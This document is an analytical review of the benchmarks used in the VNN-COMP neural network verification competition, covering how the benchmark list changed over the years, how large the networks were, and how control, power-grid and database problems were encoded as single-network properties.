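| SAT ReLU | synthetic test for wrong answers | | | | | R |
| cersyve | control | | | | | R |
| MalBeWare | malware classification | | | | | R |
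| ReLUSplitter | synthetic, from the NeuralSAT team | | | | | E |

Of the 38 names in the table, all except Cifar2020 were scored at least once. Only NN4Sys had a scored benchmark in all five years, though its networks changed. Its six networks in 2022 were two learned indexes and four that estimated how many records a database query would return. By 2024 the proposers had added six that choose the picture quality of streamed video, bringing the total to twelve.

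### What came and went

Benchmarks often disappeared when their proposers stopped competing. Five of the eight benchmarks scored in 2021 were not scored in 2022. Two of these were Eran and Verivital, and neither the ERAN tool nor NNV, the verifier from the Verivital group at Vanderbilt University, entered in 2022. Part of the ERAN team returned with a new verifier, MN-BaB, and a new benchmark, SRI ResNet A/B. The α,β-CROWN team replaced Cifar10_resnet with Large ResNets, whose stated aim was to continue scaling up the earlier networks. Marabou-cifar10 was dropped although the Marabou team was still competing, and ACAS Xu was kept but not scored.

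The nine benchmarks added in 2022 widened the list more than those added in any other year before 2024. They included the first image segmentation task (deciding whether each pixel belongs to an object), the first industrial networks, and the first networks from reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and reward.

Eight of the twelve benchmarks scored in 2022 were not scored in 2023. Four of them (MNIST FC, Cifar Bias Field, SRI ResNet A/B and Oval21) came from teams that did not enter a tool in 2023. The α,β-CROWN team and Stanley Bak, who both competed in 2023, each kept one of their two scored benchmarks from 2022 and replaced the other. The α,β-CROWN team replaced Large ResNets with the vision transformers, and Bak replaced Reach Prob Density with cGAN, which he proposed with two Stony Brook colleagues. One would expect this if the 2022 limit of two benchmarks per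 team still applied.

The eight sets that left the scored list still ran in 2023, but unscored. In the 2023 report, Brix and colleagues give unscored results for 13 sets from 2022, which were all of that year's sets except ACAS Xu and Collins RUL CNN. Those two were already on the scored list. NN4Sys, TLL Verify Bench and VGGNet16 therefore ran twice, once in their 2022 form and once in a scored 2023 form. Carvana UNet was also among the 13.

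The 2023 headline count includes four unscored benchmarks: MetaRoom, Yolo, CCTSDB YOLO and Collins YOLO Robustness. YOLO is a family of networks that find and label objects in a picture. All four benchmarks seem to have moved into the scored list in 2024. For Collins YOLO Robustness this is inferred, because the name changed. The 2024 list has a benchmark called Collins Aerospace with about 1.2 million varying inputs, the number of values in a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels. MetaRoom, which had results from four tools in 2023, entered the regular track. The three detection benchmarks, with results from one, two and three tools, went to the extended track.

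Two of the other six new benchmarks in 2024, CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, use the same two image collections as Large ResNets in 2022, but as separate benchmarks. The remaining four in the 2024 report by Brix and colleagues were CORA, LinearizeNN, LSNC and safeNLP, which was the first benchmark on language.

The competition added five benchmarks in 2025, four of them in the regular track. Three of the five are synthetic, meaning they exist to test verifiers and their networks serve no application.

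### How many benchmarks did 2022 have?

The organisers' documents give different benchmark counts for 2022. The three-year review gives a total of 12 scored benchmarks and one unscored, but its breakdown by network type adds up to 11. The 2022 report by Müller and colleagues lists 12 scored benchmarks and two unscored ones, ACAS Xu and Cifar2020, with results for both. The review mentions Cifar2020 elsewhere as an unscored extra, so its total omits ACAS Xu.

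The missing scored benchmark must be convolutional. The review counts three convolutional benchmarks for 2022, all on CIFAR-10, whereas the 2022 report lists four: Cifar Bias Field, Oval21, VGGNet16 and Collins RUL CNN. Only the first two use CIFAR-10. The review may have omitted one of the four and labelled the others carelessly. It may instead have included Cifar2020, as its 2021 list suggests. The categories in that list add up to nine, which is the eight scored benchmarks plus Cifar2020. If the review did the same for 2022, its three convolutional benchmarks were Cifar Bias Field, Oval21 and Cifar2020, and it left out VGGNet16 and Collins RUL CNN. The review gives VGGNet16's parameter count as the maximum for 2022, so leaving it off the list would be an oversight rather than a decision not to count it.

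Under either explanation, 12 is the right number of scored benchmarks, with SRI ResNet A/B as one entry.

### ACAS Xu and MNIST

ACAS Xu has been in every edition of the contest. Its instances and time limit were the same in 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2025. In 2021 it was the only benchmark that all twelve teams entered. In 2022 it was an unscored extra, which explains the gap in the review for that year, and only four tools had results on it. Of these, nnenum solved all 186 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 185. ACAS Xu was scored again in 2023, when six of the seven tools had results on it, and the teams have voted it into the regular track ever since.

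MNIST accounted for three of the five benchmarks in 2020, three of eight in 2021 (MNIST FC, Eran and Verivital) and one of twelve in 2022. MNIST FC stopped being scored in 2023, and from then on no scored benchmark had MNIST in its name.

The competition still uses MNIST digits. Dist Shift, which the Marabou team proposed in 2023, joins an MNIST classifier to a second network that generates sheared, or slanted, versions of a digit. The verifier has to prove that the classifier reads the digit correctly throughout a range of shears. Dist Shift has been in the regular track since 2024. The CORA benchmark, also in the regular track, has one set of networks with 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST image.

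CIFAR-10 followed a similar pattern, but later. Three scored benchmarks used it in 2021 and three in 2022, but only the vision transformers did in 2023.

### What the benchmarks were about

The table below groups the scored benchmarks by subject. Each cell gives the number of benchmarks and their share of that year's scored list. The figures for 2024 and 2025 combine both tracks.

| Year | Image classification | Other vision | Control and aviation | Software and power systems | Language | Synthetic |
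|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 (80%) | 0 | 1 (20%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 6 (75%) | 0 | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 6 (50%) | 1 (8%) | 3 (25%) | 1 (8%) | 0 | 1 (8%) |
| 2023 | 4 (40%) | 1 (10%) | 2 (20%) | 2 (20%) | 0 | 1 (10%) |
| 2024 | 8 (40%) | 4 (20%) | 4 (20%) | 2 (10%) | 1 (5%) | 1 (5%) |
| 2025 | 8 (32%) | 4 (16%) | 5 (20%) | 3 (12%) | 1 (4%) | 4 (16%) |

Some of these assignments are judgement calls:

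- Dist Shift counts as image classification, although the 2023 report labels it distribution-shift detection, because the property concerns a digit classifier.
- cGAN counts as other vision. Its networks draw a camera view of a car ahead and then estimate the distance to it, so it could also go under driving.
- Collins RUL CNN is under aviation, though it concerns maintenance and not flight.
- TLL Verify Bench is synthetic because its proposer generated the networks at random.
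- MalBeWare is under software systems, and ReLUSplitter under synthetic tests. Moving either of them to image classification would add four percentage points to its share for 2025.

None of these choices changes the main trend. Image classification fell from four-fifths of the list to about a third, even though the number of such benchmarks doubled from four to eight. The share of vision as a whole fell less evenly, from 50% in 2023 to 48% in 2025, with a rise to 60% in 2024 when the detection benchmarks were added.

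Control and aviation peaked at 25% of benchmarks in 2022 and have made up 20% in each year since. ACAS Xu alone made up 20% in 2020, so control and aviation did not gain the share that image classification lost. Power grids, databases and malware together made up 12% in 2025, less than in 2023. The clearest gain between 2024 and 2025 was in synthetic tests, which went from one benchmark to four. The mix broadened, but a growing part of the new material comes from researchers testing verifiers rather than from people who want to deploy a network.

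In 2025, six of the nine extended-track benchmarks were on vision, including all three on object detection. Only six of the 16 benchmarks in the regular track, which decides the main placings, were on vision, and five of those were on image classification. Another four regular-track benchmarks were on control and aviation. A tool could therefore do well in the main ranking without handling an object detector, a vision transformer for classifying images or a network as large as VGGNet16.

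A benchmark's subject also affects which methods work well, because benchmarks outside image classification tend to have few varying inputs, and a verifier can often handle these by splitting the input ranges. In 2020, only ACAS Xu had 30 or fewer varying inputs. In 2022, five of the twelve benchmarks did: NN4Sys, TLL Verify Bench, RL Benchmarks, Reach Prob Density and Cifar Bias Field, which is about images but describes each disturbance with only 16 numbers. In 2024, seven of the twenty did. A team that supports only neuron splitting, or only input splitting, is now at a disadvantage on a sizeable part of the list.

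### The 2026 list

According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 contest had 30 benchmarks, 24 in the regular track and 6 in the extended track. The regular track held 80% of the benchmarks, up from 60% in 2024 and 64% in 2025. The extended track had nine benchmarks in 2025, so at least three of them moved to the regular track or left the contest, which no benchmark had done between 2024 and 2025. The regular track gained at least eight benchmarks, compared with four the year before. It again included ACAS Xu.

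## How far did the vision benchmarks grow in size and complexity?

The largest network in the competition grew about 160-fold between 2020 and 2022, and no larger one has appeared since. The table below gives parameter counts. Its last column covers only benchmarks that the organisers first scored that year, and the sizes from 2023 on come from the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues.

| Year | Largest scored network | Largest network in a newly scored benchmark |
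|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 855,600 | 855,600 |
| 2021 | 42,059,431 (NN4Sys) | 42,059,431 (NN4Sys) |
| 2022 | 138,356,520 (VGGNet16) | 138,356,520 (VGGNet16) |
| 2023 | 138,356,520 (VGGNet16) | 68 million (cGAN) |
| 2024 | 138,356,520 (VGGNet16) | 7.4 million (MetaRoom) |
| 2025 | 138,356,520 (VGGNet16) | 1.7 million (SoundnessBench) |

Benchmark size jumped in 2021 because of a database index whose weights were mostly zeros, and again in 2022 because of a single image classifier. The largest new benchmark has been smaller every year since.

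The last column leaves out Yolo, an object detector first scored in 2024, because its published size can't be right. Kaulen and colleagues list it at 22,000 to 37 million parameters, with 1 to 308 varying inputs. In the same table, NN4Sys has the same maximum size, range of inputs and mix of ReLU and sigmoid neurons. Yolo's proposers describe one network, which can't have a range of sizes, and its input is a colour picture of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 values. Somebody probably copied most of the row by mistake.

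Apart from VGGNet16 and cGAN, the largest vision network with a reliable count has 7.4 million parameters. After 2022, the vision benchmarks changed mainly in their architectures and the kinds of properties verifiers had to prove.

### A full-size network with small disturbances

Stanley Bak proposed VGGNet16 in 2022 to scale up the networks under analysis. It uses the 2014 architecture VGG-16 to classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Müller and colleagues report that it has 13.6 million neurons, about 36 times as many as the next-largest network of that year. Among the vision benchmarks with published descriptions, only VGGNet16 uses a standard architecture from general computer vision without changes.

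Bak simplified the properties instead. An input picture has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. Some instances allow only one value to vary and others allow many thousands, with the affected pixels picked at random. In 2022 the largest disturbance covered about 95,000 values, because disturbing the whole picture caused problems for the public software that reads property files. The 2023 version goes up to all 150,528, according to Brix and colleagues.

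A small disturbance leaves most of the network's neurons unchanged. VGG-16 uses 3-by-3-pixel filters, so changing one input value affects at most nine positions in each of the first layer's 64 maps, or 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The affected area widens from layer to layer, but every neuron outside it has a single known value, so the verifier doesn't need to split it into cases.

The network also contains max pooling, which nnenum, Bak's own verifier, could not previously handle. In 2022 his team added a step to the tool that rewrites max pooling as several ReLU layers. The conversion is exact because the larger of two numbers a and b equals b + ReLU(a − b).

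In 2022 α,β-CROWN settled 15 VGGNet16 instances. In 2025 it settled all 18, 17 of them with a proof, and nnenum settled 15 without a GPU. Bak's description gives no value for ε, so these proofs are hard to compare with those for smaller classifiers.

### Why much smaller networks can be harder

The smallest image classifiers in the 2025 competition are two vision transformers from the α,β-CROWN team, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. A vision transformer splits an image into square patches and uses an operation called attention in each layer to update every patch with information from all the others.

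The team considered ordinary vision transformers too difficult to verify, so it built shallow and narrow ones. One has two layers and splits each CIFAR-10 image into four patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The other has three layers and uses 16 patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Both have three attention heads. ViT-Base, the smallest model in the 2020 paper that introduced the architecture, has 12 layers, 12 heads and 86 million parameters, more than 1,100 times as many as either benchmark network.

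The team also replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales values using an average and a spread computed from the current input, so the verifier would have to bound a division by a number that varies with the input. Batch normalisation uses constants fixed after training, which makes it a linear step. The resulting networks classify 59.78% and 62.21% of undisturbed test images correctly. Some of the errors probably come from training the networks to resist attacks, which tends to lower accuracy.

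At ε = 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 transformer instances in 2025, PyRAT proved 83 and NeuralSAT 67. α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the instances unresolved on these networks, which have fewer than 80,000 parameters, although it settled every instance on a network with 138 million.

Much of the difficulty comes from the property being verified and the network's operations. All 3,072 input values may vary at once, so few neurons keep a fixed value. Attention also multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, then applies softmax, which turns the results into weights that add up to one. Like the sigmoid neurons of 2020, these operations never become exactly linear, however finely the verifier splits them.

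The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because the α,β-CROWN team left out images that a simple method could prove or an attack could break, while Bak drew his at random. Each transformer instance also has a limit of 100 seconds, whereas 18 instances could take 20 minutes each under the six-hour cap. These differences affect difficulty without changing the parameter count, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap is due to attention alone.

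The other vision benchmarks of 2025 also show no clear link between size and difficulty. The last column below gives the instances that α,β-CROWN, that year's winner, verified or falsified.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Varying inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| cGAN | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
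| CIFAR100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 of 6 |
| Traffic Signs Recognition | 905,000 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 43 of 45 |
| CORA | 575,000 and 1.1 million | 784 and 3,072 | 153 of 180 |
| Dist Shift | 342,000 to 855,000 | 792 | 72 of 72 |
| CCTSDB | 100,000 | 2 | 39 of 39 |
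| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| Yolo | unclear | 8,112 | 61 of 72 |

### Residual networks that shrank on reuse

The α,β-CROWN team's 2022 Large ResNets benchmark had one network for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and four for CIFAR-100, which has 100. The smallest network had 11 layers and the largest 21. One of the CIFAR-100 networks had almost the same layout as ResNet-18, a standard residual network.

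When the team trained only for provable robustness, the networks were inaccurate and could be verified with very simple bounds, which would have made a poor contest. When it trained only against attacks, the networks could not be verified. The team therefore combined the two objectives, with 95% or 99% of the weight on provable robustness. The CIFAR-100 networks classified between 51.6% and 54.6% of undisturbed images correctly, and the TinyImageNet network classified 35.0% correctly. These networks are much closer to practical classifiers in structure than in accuracy.

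In 2024 the team brought the networks back as two benchmarks, CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet. It kept two of the four CIFAR-100 networks and dropped the smallest and the largest. The 2022 version had 98 images spread over five networks, with time limits of 200 to 300 seconds that added up to six hours. Each new benchmark has 200 instances with a limit of 100 seconds per instance, so there are now about four times as many problems and less time for each.

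Müller and colleagues report 10.1 and 15.2 million parameters for the two surviving CIFAR-100 networks and 14.4 million for the TinyImageNet network. Kaulen and colleagues report 2.5, 3.8 and 3.6 million for the same three, about a quarter as many. A parameter in the usual 32-bit format takes four bytes, so the 2022 figures may be sizes in megabytes mislabelled as parameter counts. Neither report comments on the difference. If this guess is right, the largest network in the family had about 7.9 million parameters in 2022, and the largest still in use has 3.8 million.

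Even within this family, the parameter count is a poor guide to the number of neurons. The CIFAR-100 network with the most parameters had 68,836 ReLUs, while the ResNet-18 lookalike had 286,820 with half as many parameters. In the table, α,β-CROWN solved 46 more instances of TinyImageNet than of CIFAR-100, although TinyImageNet has twice as many classes and three times as many varying inputs.

### From one label per picture to objects and outlines

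The competition has also included image segmentation and object detection, two vision tasks in which the network locates things in a picture. In object detection, it draws boxes around them.

Carvana UNet, the 2022 segmentation benchmark, uses photographs of cars reduced to 31 by 47 pixels. The simpler of its two networks has four convolutional layers, each with normalisation and ReLUs, and lacks the layers that a U-Net uses to shrink an image and then enlarge it. The other network adds one pooling layer to shrink the image and one layer to enlarge it again.

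The proposers then had to reduce a picture-sized output to something a short property file could describe. They added a fourth input channel to the three colour channels, holding a segmentation that a model had produced beforehand. The network compares its own labels with this segmentation and outputs the number of matching pixels. The property requires more than 1,314 of the 1,457 pixels to match, or about 90%, at ε = 1/255 or 3/255. This is a clever way around the limits of the file format, but it treats all errors alike, so the property still holds if as many as 142 wrong pixels lie together along one side of the car.

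In 2022 α,β-CROWN proved 39 of the 72 instances, MN-BaB 19 and VeriNet 3. No other tool proved any.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed Yolo, a cut-down version of the object detector YOLOv2. YOLOv2 usually takes images of 416 by 416 pixels and divides them into a grid of 13 by 13 cells, with five candidate boxes for each cell. The benchmark keeps the grid and the boxes, but its images are 52 by 52 pixels, one sixty-fourth as many. The team also replaced the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, with a much smaller one. It trained the network against attacks and penalized large weights.

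The network still outputs 21,125 numbers, which give a position, a confidence score and class scores for each of five boxes in each of 169 cells. The verifier must prove that at least one box still finds the same object, with a confidence above a set threshold, however the picture varies within the allowed limits. This proof rules out missing the object, but the network may still report false objects elsewhere. The property applies to the raw output, before the step that normally discards overlapping boxes.

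The two other detection benchmarks, Collins Aerospace and CCTSDB, have no published descriptions. In 2025 α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, the only tools with results on Collins Aerospace, settled all six instances by finding counterexamples, so no tool proved a property of its detector, which has 1.2 million varying inputs. CCTSDB, which covers road signs, has only two varying inputs. Yolo is therefore the only detection benchmark in which verifiers proved properties of a detector while the whole image could vary.

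### Shadows, slants and camera movements

Most image benchmarks let each pixel vary independently, which resembles deliberate tampering more than anything a camera would produce. Several proposers wanted to verify more natural changes, but VNN-LIB can't express these directly, so they had to build them into the network or approximate them with a separate range for each pixel.

The VeriNet team's Cifar Bias Field benchmark (2022) tests a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight convolutional layers against smooth changes in brightness across an image. For each image, the team placed an extra layer in front of the classifier that turns 16 numbers into a brightness change and adds it to the image. The verifier then handles 16 varying inputs instead of 3,072, but every image needs its own network. α,β-CROWN settled 70 instances that year.

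The Marabou team's Dist Shift benchmark works the same way for slanted handwritten digits, except that a trained generative network produces the change. Another trained network first estimates the typical slant for the given digit, and the verifier checks a small region around that estimate. Kaulen and colleagues list 792 varying inputs, eight more than the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, but probably only the extra eight vary, because the benchmark's description treats the image as fixed. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA each settled every instance in 2025. A proof covers the slants that the generative network can draw, so its value for real handwriting depends on how well that network reproduces slanted writing.

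cGAN depends even more on a generative network. Its generator takes a distance and four noise values and draws the view from a car with a vehicle ahead at that distance. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the picture and estimates the distance. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays within a range slightly wider than the range of distances given to the generator. Some versions use convolutional layers and others a vision transformer, and the pictures have 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels.

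The networks are manageable despite their size because only five inputs vary. The picture is only an intermediate result, and the proof covers only pictures that the generator produces. If the generator never produces a vehicle in fog, no proof covers fog. The property also compares two trained networks with each other, so their distances could match while the picture shows something else.

MetaRoom took the opposite approach. Its classifiers recognise 20 kinds of indoor object, and the property concerns a camera that moves or turns slightly. The only variable is how far the camera has moved or turned. The proposers computed the images along that path in advance from a dense three-dimensional model of the room and recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The verifier has to cover every combination of pixel values within those limits.

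The one-dimensional question has thus become one with 5,376 varying inputs, one for each colour value in a picture of 32 by 56 pixels. If the verifier proves the property, the classifier is also safe for the real camera movement. A counterexample is weaker evidence, because it may be a picture that no camera position produces. The movements are far smaller than the shaking of a robot's camera. Examples are 0.00001 metres forward, which is less than the width of a human hair, and a turn of 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 instances in 2025.

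### The same layout with different weights

In 2022 the MN-BaB team pointed out that no earlier benchmark had allowed a direct comparison of training methods. Its benchmark, SRI ResNet A/B, has two residual networks with the same architecture, A trained against weaker attacks and B against stronger ones. For 72 images per network, the team searched for the smallest ε, up to 0.005, at which an attack succeeded, and set the property's ε to 0.7 times that value. α,β-CROWN proved 20 instances for A and 28 for B.

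ε depends on how far each network resists the attack, so an easier distance alone doesn't explain the extra proofs for B. The verifiers found counterexamples for 12 images on A and 11 on B, even though ε was well below the smallest value at which the team's attack had succeeded.

The CORA benchmark extends this to three training methods, with networks that classify images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Standard training uses only the individual images. Interval bound propagation passes the whole box around an image through the network as ranges of values, and trains the network to classify even the worst case within those ranges correctly. Set-based training, which the CORA team developed, is similar but uses more flexible shapes than boxes.

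Parameter counts for this benchmark are a poor measure of the work involved in verification. The shared layout has about 575,000 parameters with the 784 inputs of an MNIST digit and about 1.1 million with the 3,072 inputs of a colour picture. The extra parameters are all weights connecting the inputs to the first layer, so both networks have the same number of neurons that a verifier might have to split.

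In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved 22 of the 180 instances and found counterexamples for 131. Kaulen and colleagues report results for all the networks together, so their summary doesn't show whether the two special training methods made proofs easier, which was the reason for including them. The networks also differ from practical image classifiers, which rarely use only fully connected layers.

The Traffic Signs Recognition benchmark uses binarised networks, in which nearly all weights are +1 or −1. Such networks suit cars and other devices with little computing power, because each of these weights needs only one bit of storage. The largest of the benchmark's three networks has 1,775,264 parameters, which would fit into about 230 kilobytes, compared with 7 megabytes at the usual 32 bits per weight.

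The task is also realistic. The networks sort German road signs into 43 classes, using images of 30 by 30 to 64 by 64 pixels, a reasonable size for a sign cropped from a larger camera image. The best network classifies 96.45% of the German signs correctly, but 81.50% of Chinese signs. Of the competition's image classifiers with a published accuracy, it comes closest to one that somebody might use.

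The sign function causes the difficulty because it jumps from −1 to +1 at zero and is flat everywhere else. Gradient-based attacks get no direction from a flat function, and bounds on a neuron close to the jump must cover both values. The proposers checked three images on each network at five perturbation sizes from 1 to 15, presumably on the 0-to-255 scale. In 2025 only α,β-CROWN produced results. It found counterexamples for 43 of the 45 instances and left the other two open, so no tool proved any property of these networks that year.

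## How were problems from control, aviation, power grids and software turned into benchmarks?

Engineers usually want to know whether a whole system behaves correctly, such as whether a drone stays stable or a power line overheats, but a VNN-LIB 1.0 file can only limit the inputs and outputs of one network. Proposers from fields outside vision therefore built whatever the file couldn't express into the network as extra layers, so that the remaining question was a simple limit on an output. Vision proposers sometimes added a layer in front of a classifier because VNN-LIB 1.0 could not describe a shadow or a slanted digit, but they relied on this method much less.

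The table lists the 2025 benchmarks from outside vision, ordered by the size of their smallest network. TLL Verify Bench is the only synthetic test included. The sizes come from Kaulen and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Varying inputs | What the proposers built into the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | a drone's movement, controller and stability function |
| cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | a system's movement, controller and safety limits |
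| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | nothing |
| ml4acopf | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | the equations of a power grid |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | nothing |
| TLL Verify Bench | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | nothing, but a changed layout |
| NN4Sys | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | several networks merged into one |
| Collins RUL CNN | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | nothing |
| MalBeWare | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | unknown |
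| LinearizeNN | 203,000 | 4 | an image generator and a linear model |

Many of these networks are tiny. LSNC-ReLU has fewer parameters than an ACAS Xu network has neurons, and no network in cersyve or safeNLP has more than about 4,000 parameters. The largest network in the table, from TLL Verify Bench, has many weights that are zero. Small networks are realistic for control, where a network takes in a few measurements and outputs a few commands, but less realistic for language, where safeNLP covers only the small last stage of a much larger system.

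### An aircraft on a taxiway, step by step

Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak of the nnenum team proposed LinearizeNN, the clearest example of the method. It involves a network that uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway.

Earlier research had already replaced the camera with an image generator. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. It produces the matching image, which the controller takes as input. Together, the generator and controller form one network N with four inputs.

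Arjomandbigdeli and Bak wanted to replace this network with something easier to analyse. They divided the inputs into regions and approximated the network in each region by a linear formula, Ax + b, plus a margin of error from U_lb to U_ub. The approximation is only trustworthy if the network really stays within the margin, so the property is:

for every x in the region, Ax + b + U_lb ≤ N(x) ≤ Ax + b + U_ub.

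Both limits move with x. The proposers regarded a condition that links an output to the inputs as beyond VNN-LIB 1.0, so they changed the network:

1. They added a skip connection, which carries the four inputs around the network and places them next to its output. The enlarged network outputs both N(x) and x.
2. They added a linear layer that combines these outputs. In effect it computes the error of the linear formula, d(x) = N(x) − Ax − b.
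3. The property file then only has to require that d lies between U_lb and U_ub, which are fixed numbers.

For example, suppose a one-neuron network computes N(x) = ReLU(x) for x from −1 to 1, and its output must stay within 0.3 of the linear formula 0.5x + 0.25. The permitted range for N(x) runs from −0.55 to 0.05 at x = −1 and from 0.45 to 1.05 at x = 1, so fixed limits on N(x) can't express the requirement. After the change, the output is d(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x − 0.25, and the limits are −0.3 and 0.3 for every x.

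The change also affects verification. Passing plain ranges through the two paths separately gives a range for d from −0.75 to 1.25, because it ignores that both paths start from the same x. The linear bounds of the CROWN family keep track of x on both paths and give the exact range, from −0.25 to 0.25, without splitting. A tool therefore has to read skip connections, and it has to bound the two paths together to get a useful answer.

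A proof for a region shows that the network's output there always stays within the margin of the linear formula. A prediction of the aircraft's path that uses the formula and its margin therefore also holds for the network. The benchmark doesn't include such a prediction, so no instance shows that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. The proof also applies only to images that the generator can produce. Because A and b differ between regions, the benchmark needs several network files for one controller. Ladner and colleagues list ten networks and 60 property files for the 2026 contest.

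### Drones and other moving systems

LinearizeNN checks one reaction at a time. Two other benchmarks are meant to cover a system's behaviour over an unlimited time, so they need the system's dynamics, the rule that gives its next state from its present state and the controller's command.

The first is cersyve, from researchers at Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University. It uses a safety certificate, a trained function V that marks some states as safe. If V(x) ≤ 0 marks the safe states, h(x) ≤ 0 means that the state x respects the safety limits, and f(x) is the state that follows x under the controller, the two conditions are:

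if V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0 (constraint satisfaction);

if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x)) ≤ 0 (forward invariance).

The first condition requires that no state marked safe breaks a safety limit. The second requires that a system in a marked state always moves to another marked state. Together they guarantee that a system starting in a marked state stays within the limits however long it runs. This guarantee is much stronger than robustness around one image, and the verifier has to prove it for the whole state space, not just for small boxes.

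The second condition depends on the value of V at the present state and at the next one, which is computed from the controller and the dynamics. VNN-LIB 1.0 has no way to connect these parts, so the proposers merged them into one ReLU network for each task. The property file then needs only two inequalities on the outputs. The tasks have two to six state variables, so the networks can stay below about 4,000 parameters.

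Each task has two networks, a pre-trained certificate and one that the proposers trained further. The 2026 contest had 12 networks, and the best tools verified six and found counterexamples for the other six. This result would fit six tasks in which the pre-trained certificate fails and the further-trained one holds, though Ladner and colleagues don't break the results down that way.

A cersyve proof is only as reliable as its model of the system. The proposers write that some tasks have nonlinear dynamics, yet Kaulen and colleagues list only linear layers, residual connections and ReLUs for the benchmark. The benchmark must therefore use a piecewise linear approximation of any smooth nonlinear dynamics, and a certificate that holds for the approximation could fail for the original dynamics.

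LSNC-ReLU makes this replacement openly. This benchmark from the α,β-CROWN team concerns the stability of a drone that moves in a vertical plane and is controlled by a neural network. Engineers prove stability with a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like measure that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. If V falls at every state where V(x) < c, except the target, then a drone that starts in this region and stays in it will settle at the target.

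The difficulty is that a drone's movement involves the sine and cosine of its tilt. The 2024 version kept these functions in the network. In 2025 the team replaced them with a small ReLU network trained to imitate the drone's movement. The result has 275 parameters and six varying inputs, presumably two for position, one for tilt, and the speed of each.

Each instance covers the ring of states where c₁ < V(x) < c₂, with c₁ and c₂ chosen at random. Since this condition depends on V, which the network computes, V has to be one of the network's outputs.

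The benchmark does not guarantee that the actual drone is stable, for two reasons. The randomly chosen rings may not cover the whole region, and each ring leaves out the states close to the target, where V is nearly zero. The proof is also about an imitation of the drone's movement, and the team's description gives no limit on how far the imitation may be from the real equations, which a proof for the actual drone would need. The change did allow more tools to read the problem. LSNC-ReLU entered the regular track in 2026, after a year in the extended track.

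Another competition, ARCH-COMP, already covers questions about how a controlled system behaves over time. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes ARCH-COMP's category for controllers connected to a system that follows differential equations. Several verifiers, including CORA and NNV, have techniques for both these problems and the kind used in VNN-COMP. A control benchmark in VNN-COMP must express its question as a single pass through a single network. This works for conditions on one step, such as "V falls". To ask where a system will be after ten seconds, the proposer has to copy the controller and the dynamics into the network once for every step.

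### A power grid with its own checker

Grid operators must decide how much each generator should produce so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost, without overloading any line. This is the AC optimal power flow problem, or ACOPF. Solving it exactly takes time, so researchers train networks to predict the solution from the demand. These predictions can break physical limits, and in the ml4acopf benchmark, verifiers check how large the violations can be.

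The network has two parts. The first is an ordinary ReLU network that predicts the solution. The second, which is untrained, puts the predicted values into the grid's equations and outputs how much they violate each constraint. The equations multiply voltages by one another and by the sines and cosines of differences between angles. VNN-LIB can't express sines and cosines, so the proposers put the calculation in the network.

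The benchmark checks four kinds of constraint:

- Power balance: the power arriving at each point of the grid equals the power leaving it.
- Thermal limits: no line carries more power than it can bear.
- Generation bounds: every generator stays within its minimum and maximum output.
- Voltage bounds: every voltage stays within its permitted range.

The inputs are the active and reactive power that customers draw. If each customer point contributes two values, 22 varying inputs correspond to a grid with 11 customer points, and 402 to a grid with 201. Each instance starts from a demand known to have a valid solution, lets the demand vary slightly, and requires the worst violation to stay below a threshold.

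A proof of this property would be useful to an operator because it would rule out badly invalid plans for any demand in the given range. However, the proposers weakened this guarantee by adjusting both the amount of variation and the threshold according to whether a simple PGD attack could easily find a counterexample. The threshold therefore reflects roughly what the network achieves, and an operator might need a much stricter one. The proposers also acknowledge that the variations in demand don't exactly match physical laws.

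This choice suits a contest because it removes the instances that an attack would settle at once. It also shows a drawback of building conditions into the network. The property file contains only a limit on a number called Y0 or similar, while the network's layers and weights encode the actual requirement (which line, which limit, which equation). A mistake in those layers would change the requirement without changing the property file.

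ml4acopf was in the extended track in 2024 and 2025 and moved to the regular track in 2026. Its time limits that year added up to 11.5 hours, and those of LinearizeNN to 15 hours, although the organisers' printed rules still had the six-hour cap.

### Databases and video streaming

NN4Sys covers three uses of neural networks in computer systems: finding where a database stores a record, estimating how many records a query would return, and choosing the picture quality of a streamed video. Databases use the estimates to choose an efficient way to run a query.

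For the first use, the proposers replaced a tree of networks with a single network. A proof that the prediction error stays within a limit applies only to that network, so it doesn't cover a real database that runs the tree.

The other two uses have a second property, monotonicity, which means that a larger input must never produce a smaller output:

for all x and x′, if x ≤ x′, then N(x) ≤ N(x′).

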